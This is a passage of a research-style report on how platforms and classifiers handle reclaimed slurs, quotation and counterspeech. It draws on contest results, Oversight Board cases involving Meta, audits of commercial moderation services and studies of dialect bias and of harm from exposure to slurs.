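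The label "not reclaimed" is also much broader than "hostile". It covers insults, but also a post protesting that trans people are human beings, not an ideology, a celebration of Pride Day, and a post asking whether somebody sees no problem with calling people the f-word. A platform that removed every post marked "not reclaimed" would remove all three of these. The label's breadth also makes it hard to judge how much harm a classifier's errors would do. Avahi's Spanish system wrongly called 116 posts reclaimed. Leaving those posts up would be harmless if most were neutral but dangerous if most were insults, and the scores don't distinguish the two cases.

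Errors in the other direction are easier to interpret. Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 tweets that their word-counting system had misclassified. Five quoted homophobic slurs to criticise or parody them, five used a reclaimed slur in an angry or sarcastic exchange, and four made sense only with the rest of the conversation. Three were plain self-descriptions, such as a woman mentioning that she is one too. These tweets lacked the distinctive vocabulary, which was the only thing the system could use.

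### What authors' biographies added

For Italian and Spanish, the organisers ran the contest again, adding the short biography from each author's profile. They expected this to raise scores because reclamation depends heavily on who is speaking, and because an earlier EVALITA contest on stance detection had shown large gains from context.

Of the 24 systems tested both with and without biographies, including the organisers' baselines, 15 scored lower with them and nine scored higher. The largest gain was 0.034 and the largest loss was 0.155. The top score in Italian rose from 0.898 to 0.902, while the top score in Spanish fell from 0.778 to 0.738.

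Few of the small changes in score are meaningful. One team trained the same baseline five times with different random starting points, and its scores varied by about 0.03. So the contest doesn't show that biographies hurt performance, but it isn't good evidence that they help either.

Some of the losses have technical causes, and better engineering could reduce them. Most teams simply attached the biography to the end of the post, but many biographies contain nothing relevant, and teams blamed entries such as "Music lover" and "Madrid". One of the organisers' example posts is by a disabled woman who uses the Italian f-word for herself, and her biography contains only a remark that circumstances are not favourable. Another team had trained a very small model on text without emojis, and 34% of biographies contained symbols it could not represent properly, compared with 10% of tweets.

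The labels may also limit what a biography can add. Annotators, not authors, decided which uses were reclaimed, and they were asked about the terms in the sentence. A fact about the author can only help a system if it also influenced the label. If a biography showed that the author was gay but three out of five annotators thought the post looked hostile, the correct answer in the contest would still be "not reclaimed".

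### Inferring who belongs

Some biographies do state an identity, and a model might learn to recognise less obvious signs. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, tried to give their system that ability in three stages:

1. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, read each post with its author's biography and decided whether the author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. The prompt told it to consider the style of writing and anything else it thought relevant.
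2. A smaller model learned to reproduce those guesses. Its F1 score on this task was 0.74 in Italian and 0.78 in Spanish.
3. The researchers joined this "user" model to a "text" model that they had trained to detect reclaimed slurs. A learned gate, g, set how much each contributed to the final decision.

The gate mixes the lists of numbers, h, that the two models produce:

h(combined) = g × h(text) + (1 − g) × h(user)

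The gate has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each position in the list. Values near 1 give most of the weight to the text, and values near 0 give most of it to the impression of the author.

The extra components did not improve the scores. In the team's tests, the system scored 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, while an ordinary classifier given the same posts and biographies scored 0.90 and 0.67. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the contest, the system's better entries scored 0.86 and 0.70, against 0.90 and 0.70 for the organisers' baseline.

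The system also classified some plainly hostile posts as reclaimed. In one, the writer told the politician Alessandro Zan that he would stop using a string of slurs once gay people learned to respect the rights of others. In another, the writer hoped that the coronavirus would clear out a party's gay and lesbian supporters. Tedeschini and Fasulo could not establish why this happened, but one of their suggestions is that information about the author outweighed the hostility in the text. If so, a platform using such a system would give a person whose profile looked queer more freedom to abuse others.

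In their data, community membership is also only loosely connected to whether a post is reclaimed. DeepSeek judged that 430 of the 1,086 Italian training posts came from community members, but only 207 of all the posts were reclaimed. So at least 223 of the members' posts, or 52%, were not reclaimed. In Spanish the figure is at least 63%. Many of these posts are probably neutral uses of words such as "trans", and DeepSeek surely misjudged some writers, but a rule that treated members' posts as reclaimed would still be wrong more often than right.

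Annotators in the other studies also judged in-group authors case by case. Dorn and colleagues' annotators still found 15.5% of in-group posts harmful, despite instructions that excused nearly everything a group member could do. In the IYKYK study by Chance and colleagues, annotators who considered a text derogatory tended to make the same reporting decision whoever had written it. The author's assumed identity changed decisions most often when annotators saw the slur as an expression of pride. These patterns were not statistically significant, but they suggest that identity matters chiefly for posts that are not openly contemptuous.

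A stronger objection to inferring identity is that it is surveillance, whatever its purpose and even if the inference is accurate. A platform would have to estimate the sexual orientation or gender identity of everyone who posts one of the listed words, including people who have told nobody. Same-sex relations are a crime in many countries, and a file of such estimates would be useful to a hostile government, a blackmailer or a hacker. European Union data-protection law allows companies to process data about sexual orientation only on narrow grounds. An equivalent system for the n-word would have to estimate people's race.

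Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge risks to privacy and consent, and the danger of stereotyping or misclassifying people. They answer that they used the guesses only to train the model, treated them as clues in the text and not as facts about anyone, and published no results for individuals. That is a fair defence of a research project using existing data, but it would be weaker for a platform, because the trained model still infers something about each author's identity every time it runs, even if nobody sees a label.

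The benefits would also be uneven. A closeted teenager with an empty profile would look like an outsider, so the system would be more likely to flag his jokes than those of a man with a rainbow flag in his biography.

### Clues that writers choose to give

A system can use what a post reveals about its writer without building a profile of them. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) describes a simple way to do this. The researchers noticed that people often apply reclaimed slurs to themselves, so they had a language model check whether a text was about its own writer. If it was, they overrode any prediction of hate speech.

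This override protects "I'm a f-word and proud of it" without any record of the writer's orientation, and it would probably protect the man in sequins, who calls himself an abomination. It doesn't help with "Morning, f-words", which is about the writer's friends. Because it applies to the whole text, someone could also open with "I'm one myself" and then insult everyone else without being flagged.

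## What happens on platforms that allow these uses, and whose posts are removed?

Meta's written rules already allow the self-referential uses that the self-reference override tries to permit automatically, as well as empowering, condemning and reporting uses. Meta also has an exception for satire, which protects a post only if it satirises the offending words, or attributes them to someone else, in order to mock or criticise them. The man in sequins could claim this exception, but whether he would get it depends on who judges the post and how much of it they see.

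### What changed in January 2025

Before Meta rewrote its policy in January 2025, the text already required people, in Meta's words, to "clearly indicate their intent", as did the version in force in 2022. The new text still requires the intention to be clear, but a reviewer can now, at least in principle, find it clear from the context even if the writer never stated it.

The larger change was to Meta's rules on hostility without slurs. Before January 2025, Meta banned calling a protected group "freaks" or "abnormal" and expressing disgust with words such as "vile". The Intercept (2025) reported that after the change, Meta's training materials gave "Gays are freaks" as an example of newly permitted speech. Another example was a comment under a 17-year-old girl's photograph that called her the t-word, which suggests that Meta had stopped treating the word as a slur, at least in some uses.

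The stranger who calls the grooms an abomination therefore probably needs no exception, because his sentence contains no listed slur and resembles the permitted example. A gay man who calls himself the f-word needs one, since that word is still on Meta's list. So does the niece if she spells out a slur her uncle used.

### A poem in eight images

In January 2025, shortly after President Javier Milei attacked "radical feminism" and the "LGBT agenda" in a speech at the World Economic Forum, an Instagram user in Argentina posted a poem urging people to protest. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* describes the post's eight images of Spanish text, which readers swipe through. The second addresses readers who may feel unaffected because they are not gay, trans, female, retired or students, and it uses slurs for the first two groups. The fourth repeats the slur for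 gay men in a line about people who claim to have gay friends but won't protest on their behalf.

The post then went through Meta's system in four steps:

1. A day later, Meta's automated systems picked out the second image and sent it to a human moderator. They missed the fourth. No user had reported the post, which had about 1,000 likes.
2. The moderator, who could see only the second image, decided that it broke the hateful conduct policy. Meta removed that image, left the other seven up and put a strike on the account.
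3. The user appealed the same day, and a second reviewer upheld the decision.
4. The user appealed to the Oversight Board. When the Board selected the case, Meta's policy experts read all eight images, restored the missing one and cancelled the strike.

The Board announced its selection on 17 June 2025, according to Meta's *Poem About Political Protests in Argentina* (2025). The poem was a call to a demonstration that had taken place months earlier.

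The program in the first step worked roughly as its designers intended, finding slurs and asking a person about them. It also determined what that person would see. Anyone shown a single line containing two slurs, without the poem, would struggle to tell what the writer was doing.

Seeing the whole poem might not have been enough, because Meta has told the Board that it doesn't ask its ordinary reviewers to "infer intent or guess at what someone 'is really saying'". They may consider intent only when it is clear "on the face of the content". Meta's example was a post that states outright that its writer denounces the use of a slur, which poets rarely do.

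Meta's rule against inferring intent is meant to prevent bias and inconsistent decisions. This is a serious concern. In the IYKYK study, annotators from the communities that slurs target disagreed widely about the same hundred texts, and moderators have far less time for each post. But the rule doesn't make decisions neutral when unclear posts are removed by default, because the removals then fall on people who write indirectly, including poets, satirists and anyone talking to friends.

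Meta told the Board that it saw no conflict between this rule and the exceptions, and that the poet's intent was "evident from the text itself". The experts who found it evident had read the entire poem and knew something of Argentine politics. Even then, they and the Board explained the post differently. Meta read the poem as condemning the government in the vocabulary of anti-gay rhetoric. The Board thought that it also condemned indifference, and that the slurs were typical of self-styled allies who feel free to use such words but stay home from protests.

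Meta internally defines condemnation as denouncing or challenging the use of the slur or hateful conduct. The poem does not directly do either, so neither reading quite matches the definition. The Board found that the poem had elements of several exceptions but did not fit neatly into any of them. A language model that applied the internal definition literally could remove the poem even if it received all eight images.

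In November 2025, Meta explained why reviewers may see only one image from a carousel. It wrote that many images can be judged on their own, and that showing reviewers the whole carousel would take more time and could create backlogs. It was still assessing whether to follow the Board's advice to show them the whole post. Meta would not let the Board publish Meta's answers about when reviewers can see a full carousel.

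Removing a single image leaves most of the post up, but if that image is one of a poem's eight pages, the rest may mean something its author didn't intend, especially if readers can't tell that a page is missing.

### The same mistake elsewhere

The poem is one of a series. In November 2021 an Instagram account devoted to queer Arab culture posted pictures of words that people use against effeminate men. The caption, in Arabic and English, stated that the user did not "condone or encourage the use of these words" and wanted to reclaim their power. It would be difficult to make an intention much clearer. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words*, a decision from 2022, records five reviews by five moderators:

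| Review | What prompted it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A user reported nudity or sexual activity | Left up |
| 2 | A user reported sexual solicitation | Removed as hate speech |
| 3 | The author appealed | Restored |
| 4 | A user reported hate speech | Removed again |
| 5 | The author appealed | Removal upheld |

All five moderators were fluent in Arabic, so poor Arabic doesn't explain the three wrong decisions. Meta couldn't explain them because its reviewers don't record their reasons. It said the removals were made because the pictures contained two of the words, so the moderators may have given the caption little weight. No classifier started this sequence, and the user told the Board that homophobic trolls often reported the account's posts in large numbers.

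Meta made a similar error in the United States, even though the account was verified and eligible for cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts additional review. The account, which teaches people about the LGBTQ+ movement, posted a photograph of a man whose sign told people to call him "Mr" F-word. The caption quoted the writer James Baldwin on love and referred to "infinite queer beauty". According to the Oversight Board's *Heritage of Pride*, Meta removed the post and restored it only after the Board asked.

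The drag performer in the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* used a form of the f-slur about themselves in a caption thanking people who had helped with a show. This is a very clear example of what the self-referential exception covers. The performer told the Board that the post helped bring in bookings, so removing it threatened their income as well as their freedom of speech.

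In a Brazilian case from April 2026, a user posted nine images about older lesbian couples whose families called them "very close friends". Two images contained a reclaimed slur for lesbians, but Meta removed a different one. According to the Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta later explained that the text it had removed contained nothing that qualified as a slur. Reviewers in the Argentine case missed context that would have cleared the image, whereas this image needed no such context.

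The most recent group, in the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), consists of five posts that people wrote between April and November 2025, after Meta had rewritten its policy:

- **Greece:** in a podcast clip, a transgender drag queen uses the Greek equivalent of the f-word about their own walk, clothes and manner.
- **Germany:** a man filming himself in Berlin jokes in Turkish about shocking the city's Turks, and calls himself the Turkish equivalent.
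- **Ecuador:** a Facebook user affectionately calls a friend a word that people have used to demean indigenous and mestizo Ecuadorians.
- **United States:** in a rap battle, a white rapper answers a Black rapper's lines by replacing the n-word with a slur for white people.
- **India:** a video in Hindi tells the story of Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. His surname is a word that people have long used as an insult to Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy.

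Nobody could tell the last story properly without the word, because it is the man's name. Meta admitted all five errors. Only one of the posts was in English, and the Board is particularly worried about mistakes in other languages. In every case from the Arabic carousel onwards, Meta's specialists accepted that its written rules permitted the post, but ordinary reviewers or automated systems had misapplied the exceptions.

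### When quoting someone counts as supporting him

Meta has also enforced a rule that treated quotation itself as evidence of endorsement. In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect. The post contained only the quotation and Goebbels's name. The user meant to compare Donald Trump's presidency with fascism, and friends who commented seem to have understood this.

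Facebook, as Meta was then called, removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. According to the Oversight Board's *Nazi quote* (2021), the company treated any quotation from a person on its list as support for them unless the user explicitly stated a different intention. It reviewed only the post, not the comments. The Board overturned the removal, partly because the public version of the policy did not mention this presumption.

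Naming a source usually shows that the words belong to someone else, but under this presumption the name made them a violation. Enforcement could also be haphazard. The user had posted the same quotation two years earlier, and it stayed up because nobody reported it and no system detected it. Facebook's "memory" feature then prompted the user to share it again.

In December 2023 the Board considered four more removals of posts quoting Goebbels, this time a line about repeated lies becoming truth. Meta's *Goebbels Quote Bundle* (2023) acknowledges that none of the posts glorified the Nazis and that they contained neutral, informative descriptions of Nazi propaganda. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Goebbels quote* (2024) reports that the Board concluded Meta had failed to separate prohibited support from neutral or condemning speech. These cases fall outside the hate-speech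 rules, but they involve the same confusion between repeating a view and holding it.

### Why appeals don't give an error rate

The Board's reversals suggest that the problem is common, but they don't show how common. A post reaches the Board only if Meta removes it, the author appeals, and the Board selects the appeal. For a summary decision, the short form used in most of these cases, Meta must also have admitted its mistake. Every removal in a collection of such decisions would therefore be wrong whether Meta wrongly removed one reclaimed slur in a hundred or half of them.

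The Board's choice of cases hides both wrongful removals and failures to remove hateful posts. People who don't know about the Board, or who give up after the first refusal, don't appear in its decisions. The Board also takes cases in which Meta left hateful material up. In June 2026 these included an invented picture of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, which Meta removed only after the Board asked about it, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026). Comparing the number of cases of each kind would show more about the Board's priorities than about how often Meta makes each kind of error.

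Meta could supply the missing figures. In September 2024 the Board asked it to publish its internal audits of reviewers and automated systems in a form that allows comparison across languages. Meta said in a later report that it had launched the first version of a new system for measuring accuracy and would share data as the system matured. By June 2026 it had shared no data from that system, though it had earlier given the Board figures on the precision of its hate-speech enforcement.

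The cases are better evidence about how errors happen, and they suggest how a recent change at Meta may affect them. The company told the Board that it now relies more on users' reports, and less on automated searches, to find hateful conduct. That change might have prevented the removal of the Argentine poem, which no user had reported, but it would not have protected the Arabic carousel, which users reported three times. Relying on reports also carries a risk, because people who want to silence a group can file them.

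### Five commercial services

Outside researchers can't audit Meta's internal systems, but they can test the moderation services that companies sell or give away to other websites. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024 to five such services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, which makes Perspective API. The results are for an earlier generation of systems.

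The researchers used four existing datasets of texts labeled hateful or harmless. The table covers three of these datasets and gives the share of harmless texts that each service wrongly flagged. Civil Comments contains long comments by real people, HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hostility, and ToxiGen contains mostly machine-written sentences with implicit hostility.

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
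|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7.2% |
| Google | 58.4% | 76.8% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 61.2% | 16.4% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 41.1% | 5.6% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 1.2% |

Perspective scores very well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw both built the service and published that dataset. On HateXplain, every service wrongly flagged more than 40% of the harmless posts. The services had low false-positive rates on ToxiGen, but they missed between about a third and three-quarters of its hateful sentences. Perspective had the fewest false positives there and the most false negatives. One would expect these patterns from systems that react to conspicuous words.

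Some of this depends on the score above which the researchers counted a text as hateful. Hartmann and colleagues also reported a measure that doesn't depend on this threshold, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Perspective's AUC on ToxiGen was 83%, which means that a lower threshold would have caught much more hate while wrongly flagging only modestly more harmless text. Google's AUC on HateXplain was 52%, so no threshold would have worked much better than guessing.

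Two of the researchers then read a sample of 928 false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen to see what had gone wrong. They were helped by SHAP, a method that hides words in turn and uses the changes in score to estimate how much each word contributed. On texts they coded separately they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.61. These are some of their categories, as shares of each service's false positives:

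| Apparent cause | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterspeech | 9% | 9% | 7% | 6% | 9% |
| Reclaimed words | 6% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Other slurs flagged too readily | 16% | 5% | 16% | 13% | 23% |
| Dialect | 7% | 1% | 6% | 7% | 5% |
| Neutral text naming a group | 20% | 18% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Descriptive statements | 16% | 35% | 9% | 12% | 16% |
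| Hateful after all, in the researchers' view | 3% | 3% | 2% | 10% | 13% |

Counterspeech and reclaimed words together account for between 9% and 16% of each service's mistakes. Neutral and descriptive statements account for at least 22%, and for more than half of Google's. In this material, the services made more mistakes on posts that merely mentioned a group than on posts that repeated an insult.

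That comparison is weak evidence of how risky it is to use a reclaimed word. Perspective's 0% may mean only that the sample of its errors contained no reclaimed uses. HateCheck, which fixed the number of such sentences in advance, found that Perspective misjudged most of them. Datasets also contain mistakes. In the last row, the researchers judged about one in eight of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful texts with the wrong label.

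Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of topic by taking sentences that named a marginalised group and swapping in the name of a dominant one, such as "straight" for "gay". They compared about 25,700 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,200 pairs based on HateXplain. Sentences with LGBTQ+ terms scored higher than their counterparts on every service. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap was 0.24 for "gay" and 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. Terms for Latinos usually scored slightly lower than "white".

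A gap of 0.24 is enough to push many harmless sentences over a threshold of 0.5. It is unrelated to quotation or reclamation, but it would worsen the errors on both. If a gay man jokes with the f-slur and mentions that he is gay, both the slur and the mention may raise his score, although the mention should count as evidence that the joke isn't hateful.

### Is it the dialect or the words?

African American English has its own grammar and vocabulary, including words that outsiders regard as slurs or swearing. Either the grammar or the vocabulary could have caused the high rate of false positives that Sap and colleagues found on tweets in the dialect.

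In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of grammar and word choice. They trained two BERT classifiers, one on a collection of 24,783 tweets and the other on a different collection of 50,487. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that a program had rated as very likely to be in African American English. From these they picked roughly 6,000 that contained swear words or slurs, and automatically replaced each one with a milder word of similar meaning. For example, "my n-word" became "my man".

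| Label | Original wording | Milder wording | All 50,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model: hate | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| First model: offensive | 96.2% | 64.1% | 28.5% |
| Second model: hate | 27.9% | 5.5% | 5.4% |
| Second model: abusive | 67.8% | 51.0% | 19.9% |

Vocabulary clearly mattered. The second model's "hate" labels fell by four-fifths, to about the level for the whole collection. In one tweet, someone asks why one professional wrestler doesn't beat the hell out of another. The second model labeled it hate, then normal once "hell" was changed to "h***".

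Even after the swap, the first model labeled 64% of the tweets offensive, more than twice the share in the whole collection. Some replacements had failed. When the researchers checked 50 tweets by hand, only 78% of the new versions had lost all their swearing and kept their meaning. But the first model also labeled "Nah you my man bruh" offensive, and the second labeled it abusive, though it contains no swearing.

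Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of grammar. They sorted tweets by four features of African American English, such as the "be" in "they be working", which marks a habit. Each group received much the same labels as the rest, and they concluded that these features had little impact. But nearly all the tweets were in the same dialect, so if both models penalised it in general, every group would have been affected equally and the test would have shown no difference. The researchers recommend comparing each feature with its Standard American English equivalent, which would show whether the grammar itself matters.

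The experiment also doesn't isolate reclaimed slurs, because it replaced the n-word along with the b-word and ordinary swearing. No one labeled the 50,000 tweets for hatefulness. The researchers assumed that very few were hateful because Twitter had left them up. The first model's training data defined "offensive" loosely enough to include almost any profanity, so a 96% rate on tweets full of swearing partly reflects that definition. That rate becomes an injustice when a platform hides or deletes posts for being "offensive".

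### Drag queens and users with non-binary pronouns

Members of some communities insult one another affectionately without using a distinct dialect, which linguists call mock impoliteness. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) draw on research that explains it as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility. They warn that tools for measuring toxicity may miss that these insults are friendly. Hartmann and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that Perspective systematically over-flags LGBTQ communities and counterspeech. Reclaimed slurs are only part of mock impoliteness, so a system that recognised every reclaimed slur could still misread a drag queen's insult about a friend's wig.

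There is less evidence about other queer users than some accounts suggest. For *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues collected more than three million tweets by 4,051 people who gave their pronouns on Twitter. They divided them into eight groups by pronoun, such as "she", "they" and "he/they/xe", and scored the tweets with Detoxify, the classifier that Dorn later used to build QueerReclaimLex. The rarer a group's pronouns, the larger the share of its tweets that Detoxify rated highly toxic (above 0.9).

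The differences were statistically significant but small. In every group, fewer than 1% of tweets scored as highly toxic. The median toxicity score was 0.0032 for the group using "he/they/xe" and 0.0009 for those using "he", both far below any threshold a platform would use. A system that deleted only the highest-scoring tweets would therefore leave nearly everything these users wrote, though it would remove a larger share from the smaller groups.

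Dorn and colleagues suspect that the classifier misreads the dialect of queer communities, but they didn't test this. An earlier version of the paper, *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023), gives some support, since it found that users with non-binary pronouns swore less than others yet scored as more toxic. Topic could also explain the higher scores, because these users received the most toxic replies, and people who answer or describe abuse have to mention unpleasant things. Nobody checked the tweets by hand, so some may have been hostile. Cohen, in *Flagged for Being Queer*, a news story from the researchers' institute, goes further than the paper by stating that these posts are often flagged "even when they contain no harmful content".

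Dorn's later work with QueerReclaimLex is stronger evidence about words but weaker evidence about ordinary users, because it covers only posts that Detoxify had already rated toxic. It shows large errors on the few posts that contain reclaimed slurs, while the earlier study shows a small gap across everything people wrote.

### People who describe racism

A post's topic can also lead moderation algorithms to flag the people they are meant to protect. Researchers tested five widely used algorithms, including recent large language models, on posts from a neighbourhood-based social network. The algorithms were more likely to flag as toxic posts in which people described racism directed at them than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race, so an unhappy tone alone can't account for the difference. Posts about racism more often name a racial group and sometimes repeat what the offender said,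 and either is enough to raise the score many classifiers give.

Human users also disproportionately reported these posts for removal. In a follow-up experiment, seeing such a post suppressed negatively affected Black Americans who had not written it. Fewer automated searches would not protect the people who write these posts on a platform that relied on its users to choose which posts moderators review.

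## Which remedies reduce the errors, and what hate do they let through?

Every exception that protects people who quote hostile words or reclaim slurs can also be used by people who intend abuse. If a platform leaves up hostile words attributed to someone else, an abuser can present his own insult as a quotation. If it leaves up slurs that people use about their own group, he can pose as a member of that group.

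Models already struggle to detect hostility that sounds calm. In *SoftHateBench* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B caught 78.7% of ordinary hostile posts, but no more than 48.9% of posts that expressed hostility as reasoned argument. This suggests that a model instructed to allow sober reporting would also allow some attacks written in the same style. The posts weren't fake quotations, though, so the result doesn't measure how often those would go undetected.

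### Harm without hostile intent

Repeating hostile words might do harm even when the speaker means well. Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska (2026) tested this in *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires*. In their first experiment, 489 heterosexual Polish adults thought they were rating software for cleaning up recordings of crowded places (Petrova, 2026, *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds*). Some heard neutral remarks about gay people and others heard an anti-gay slur. The researchers told half of the slur group that the recording came from a pride parade, and the other half that it came from an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then rated new recordings of ordinary anti-gay hate speech and answered questions about accepting gay people, for example as neighbours.

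Conservative and moderate listeners who had heard the "pride parade" slurs found the later hate speech less offensive than people who had heard neutral remarks did. They also became less accepting of gay people. Liberals showed no significant effect. In a second experiment, with 242 conservatives, listeners again became less sensitive to hate speech.

The third experiment involved 181 gay people. Their mood fell about as much after the pride-parade slurs as after ordinary hate speech, and the reclaimed words did not reduce the effect of the insults that followed. Neither kind of recording changed their sense of power.

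Puchała and colleagues conclude that reclaimed homophobic language may do more harm than good. Their experiments don't quite support that for the greeting "Morning, f-words". Listeners heard strangers' voices and learned that a slur was reclaimed from what the researchers told them about the recording's origin, whereas a man greeted by his friends knows who is speaking and why. Attitudes in Poland, where hostile rhetoric about gay people is common, may also differ from those elsewhere. *Don't you know that you're toxic?*, a 2025 talk about how people process reclaimed slurs, reports a milder result: reclamation substantially weakens a slur's force but doesn't erase it.

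The word alone may cause some of the harm. In *Not "just words"* (2016), people who had just encountered a homophobic epithet associated fewer human-related words with gay people than those who had encountered a neutral label or a general insult. In the second study, participants exposed to the epithet without being consciously aware of it kept a greater physical distance from a gay man.

ISRA's *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice* describes studies, including a survey of 682 adolescents, that link frequent exposure to hostile language with lower sensitivity and more prejudice. A review, *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, reports that bystanders who often encounter hate intervene less. Neither source distinguishes attacks from quotations of attacks.

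This research supports limiting how widely a platform spreads a reclaimed slur more than it supports deleting it. Deletion would penalise gay writers for the reactions of conservative strangers. The Oversight Board accepts that slurs can intimidate people into silence, but holds that protecting dignity doesn't require removal when clues make a permitted use clear. Not everyone in the targeted groups wants protection from these words either. Marra, Ferrando and colleagues (2026), in *How is the reclamation of slurs perceived in Italian?*, found that LGBT+ and younger respondents accepted reclaimed language more readily than others, though opinions differed on who may use it and where.

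### Removing every copy, whatever the caption

Repeating hostile words is sometimes so dangerous that a platform may decide to ignore the writer's motive. On 12 April 2023, a Hindu procession passed through Sambalpur, a town in the Indian state of Odisha. A video shows a person on a balcony throwing a stone at the marchers, who throw stones back while people shout words that can mean "hit" or "beat". One person died in the violence during the procession, and the state government imposed a curfew and shut down the internet.

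The next day a Facebook user posted the video with the caption "Sambalpur". About 2,000 people viewed it and nobody reported it. On 16 April the police asked Meta to remove another copy, whose caption was meant to raise awareness. Meta put the video into a matching bank, a database used to find identical or nearly identical copies. It set the bank to remove every copy worldwide, including those in news reports and in posts condemning the violence. The post captioned "Sambalpur" was then matched and removed. Meta gave nobody a strike, because it knew that some of the removed posts didn't break its written rules.

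The Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023) upheld the removal of the post, and a majority also accepted removing every copy. The majority reasoned that mistakes are inevitable among hundreds of millions of posts a month, that speed mattered during continuing violence, and that leaving up incitement endangered people. They had some reason to fear hostile copies, because within 72 hours of the violence, pages and groups had posted another video, from a local news outlet, at least 34 times, often within minutes of one another, claiming that Muslims were behind the attack. But the majority thought such a sweeping measure should end when the danger passed, and preferably apply only in the places at risk. Meta had set neither limit and had no plans to lift the block.

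The minority agreed about the single post but not about the rest. They called the video "depicted incitement", a record of past incitement that doesn't incite anyone merely by being shared. They would remove such a post if its writer clearly meant to incite violence. They would also remove it if it showed no purpose such as reporting or raising awareness, and there was evidence that people were sharing similar posts to incite violence or that such posts led to it. They argued that a blanket ban leaves people in danger without news and can hide evidence against those who incited the violence. They added that a company operating at Meta's scale has to apply its exceptions at the same scale.

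The majority's reasoning depends on an emergency, so it doesn't extend easily to slurs. A video of a riot can provoke another riot while reviewers are still sorting captions, a risk that a niece's complaint about her uncle doesn't carry. The argument from scale has also weakened since 2023, because a language model could now check the caption on every copy, though it would misjudge some.

### The price of a higher threshold

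Outside emergencies, platforms have to decide how many attacks they will leave up to spare harmless posts. Take again the 1,000 invented posts containing a slur, 900 of them attacks and 100 harmless. Suppose a classifier that detects stance imperfectly scores them as follows:

| Score | Attacks | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 540 | 15 |
| From 0.5 to just under 0.9 | 315 | 55 |
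| Below 0.5 | 45 | 30 |

The operator could remove everything that scores at least 0.5, or only what scores at least 0.9:

| Threshold | Harmless posts removed | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 (5%) |
| 0.9 | 15 of 100 | 360 of 900 (40%) |

The higher threshold saves 55 harmless posts but leaves up 315 more attacks, nearly six for every post it saves. That ratio depends on the forum. In one where half of the 1,000 posts were harmless, and the classifier worked equally well, the same change would save 275 harmless posts and leave up 175 more attacks. A single threshold for a whole platform will therefore be too harsh in some forums and too lenient in others.

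A remedy works better than raising the classifier's threshold only if it lowers the scores of harmless posts more than those of attacks.

### Giving the model the whole post and the thread

Missing context looks like the easiest problem to fix. Reviewers misjudged the Argentine poem after seeing only one of its eight images, and the Oversight Board wants both reviewers and automated tools to consider whole posts.

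How much context helps depends on the posts. When Kurrek and colleagues rechecked labels on posts from a parody forum, context changed nearly half of them, but it matters far less often in ordinary discussions. *Toxicity Detection* found that about 5% of comments in one experiment received the opposite label when annotators lacked context, and that classifiers given the parent comment did no better than those without it. If context matters for only one comment in 20, even a classifier that used it perfectly would barely improve its average score. The classifiers in that study also predate today's language models, which can process a whole thread at once.

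*The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends that systems look up relevant material for each post, such as the author's past interactions or the platform's rules, and give it to the model. It cites research in which context improved detection, but warns that test results for such models are often too optimistic. Author biographies, the context tested most directly on reclaimed slurs, made little difference in the MultiPRIDE contest.

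Context can also hide an attack. A serious insult among hundreds of friendly ones looks friendly, so a model given the whole thread might clear it, even though a model given only the insult would flag it.

### Models that follow a written policy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a free model that applies an operator's written policy. Operators can change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

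*Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes two opposing policies for a model acting as moderator. One allows slurs used without dehumanising intent, while the other requires the model to remove any slur regardless of intent, and any post it is unsure about. If the niece had spelled out a slur her uncle used, the first policy should allow her post and the second should remove it.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that gave models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model answered correctly under every policy. Two other tests used existing datasets: one from OpenAI's earlier moderation research, and ToxicChat, which consists of messages to a chatbot.

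| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, the model it is based on | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
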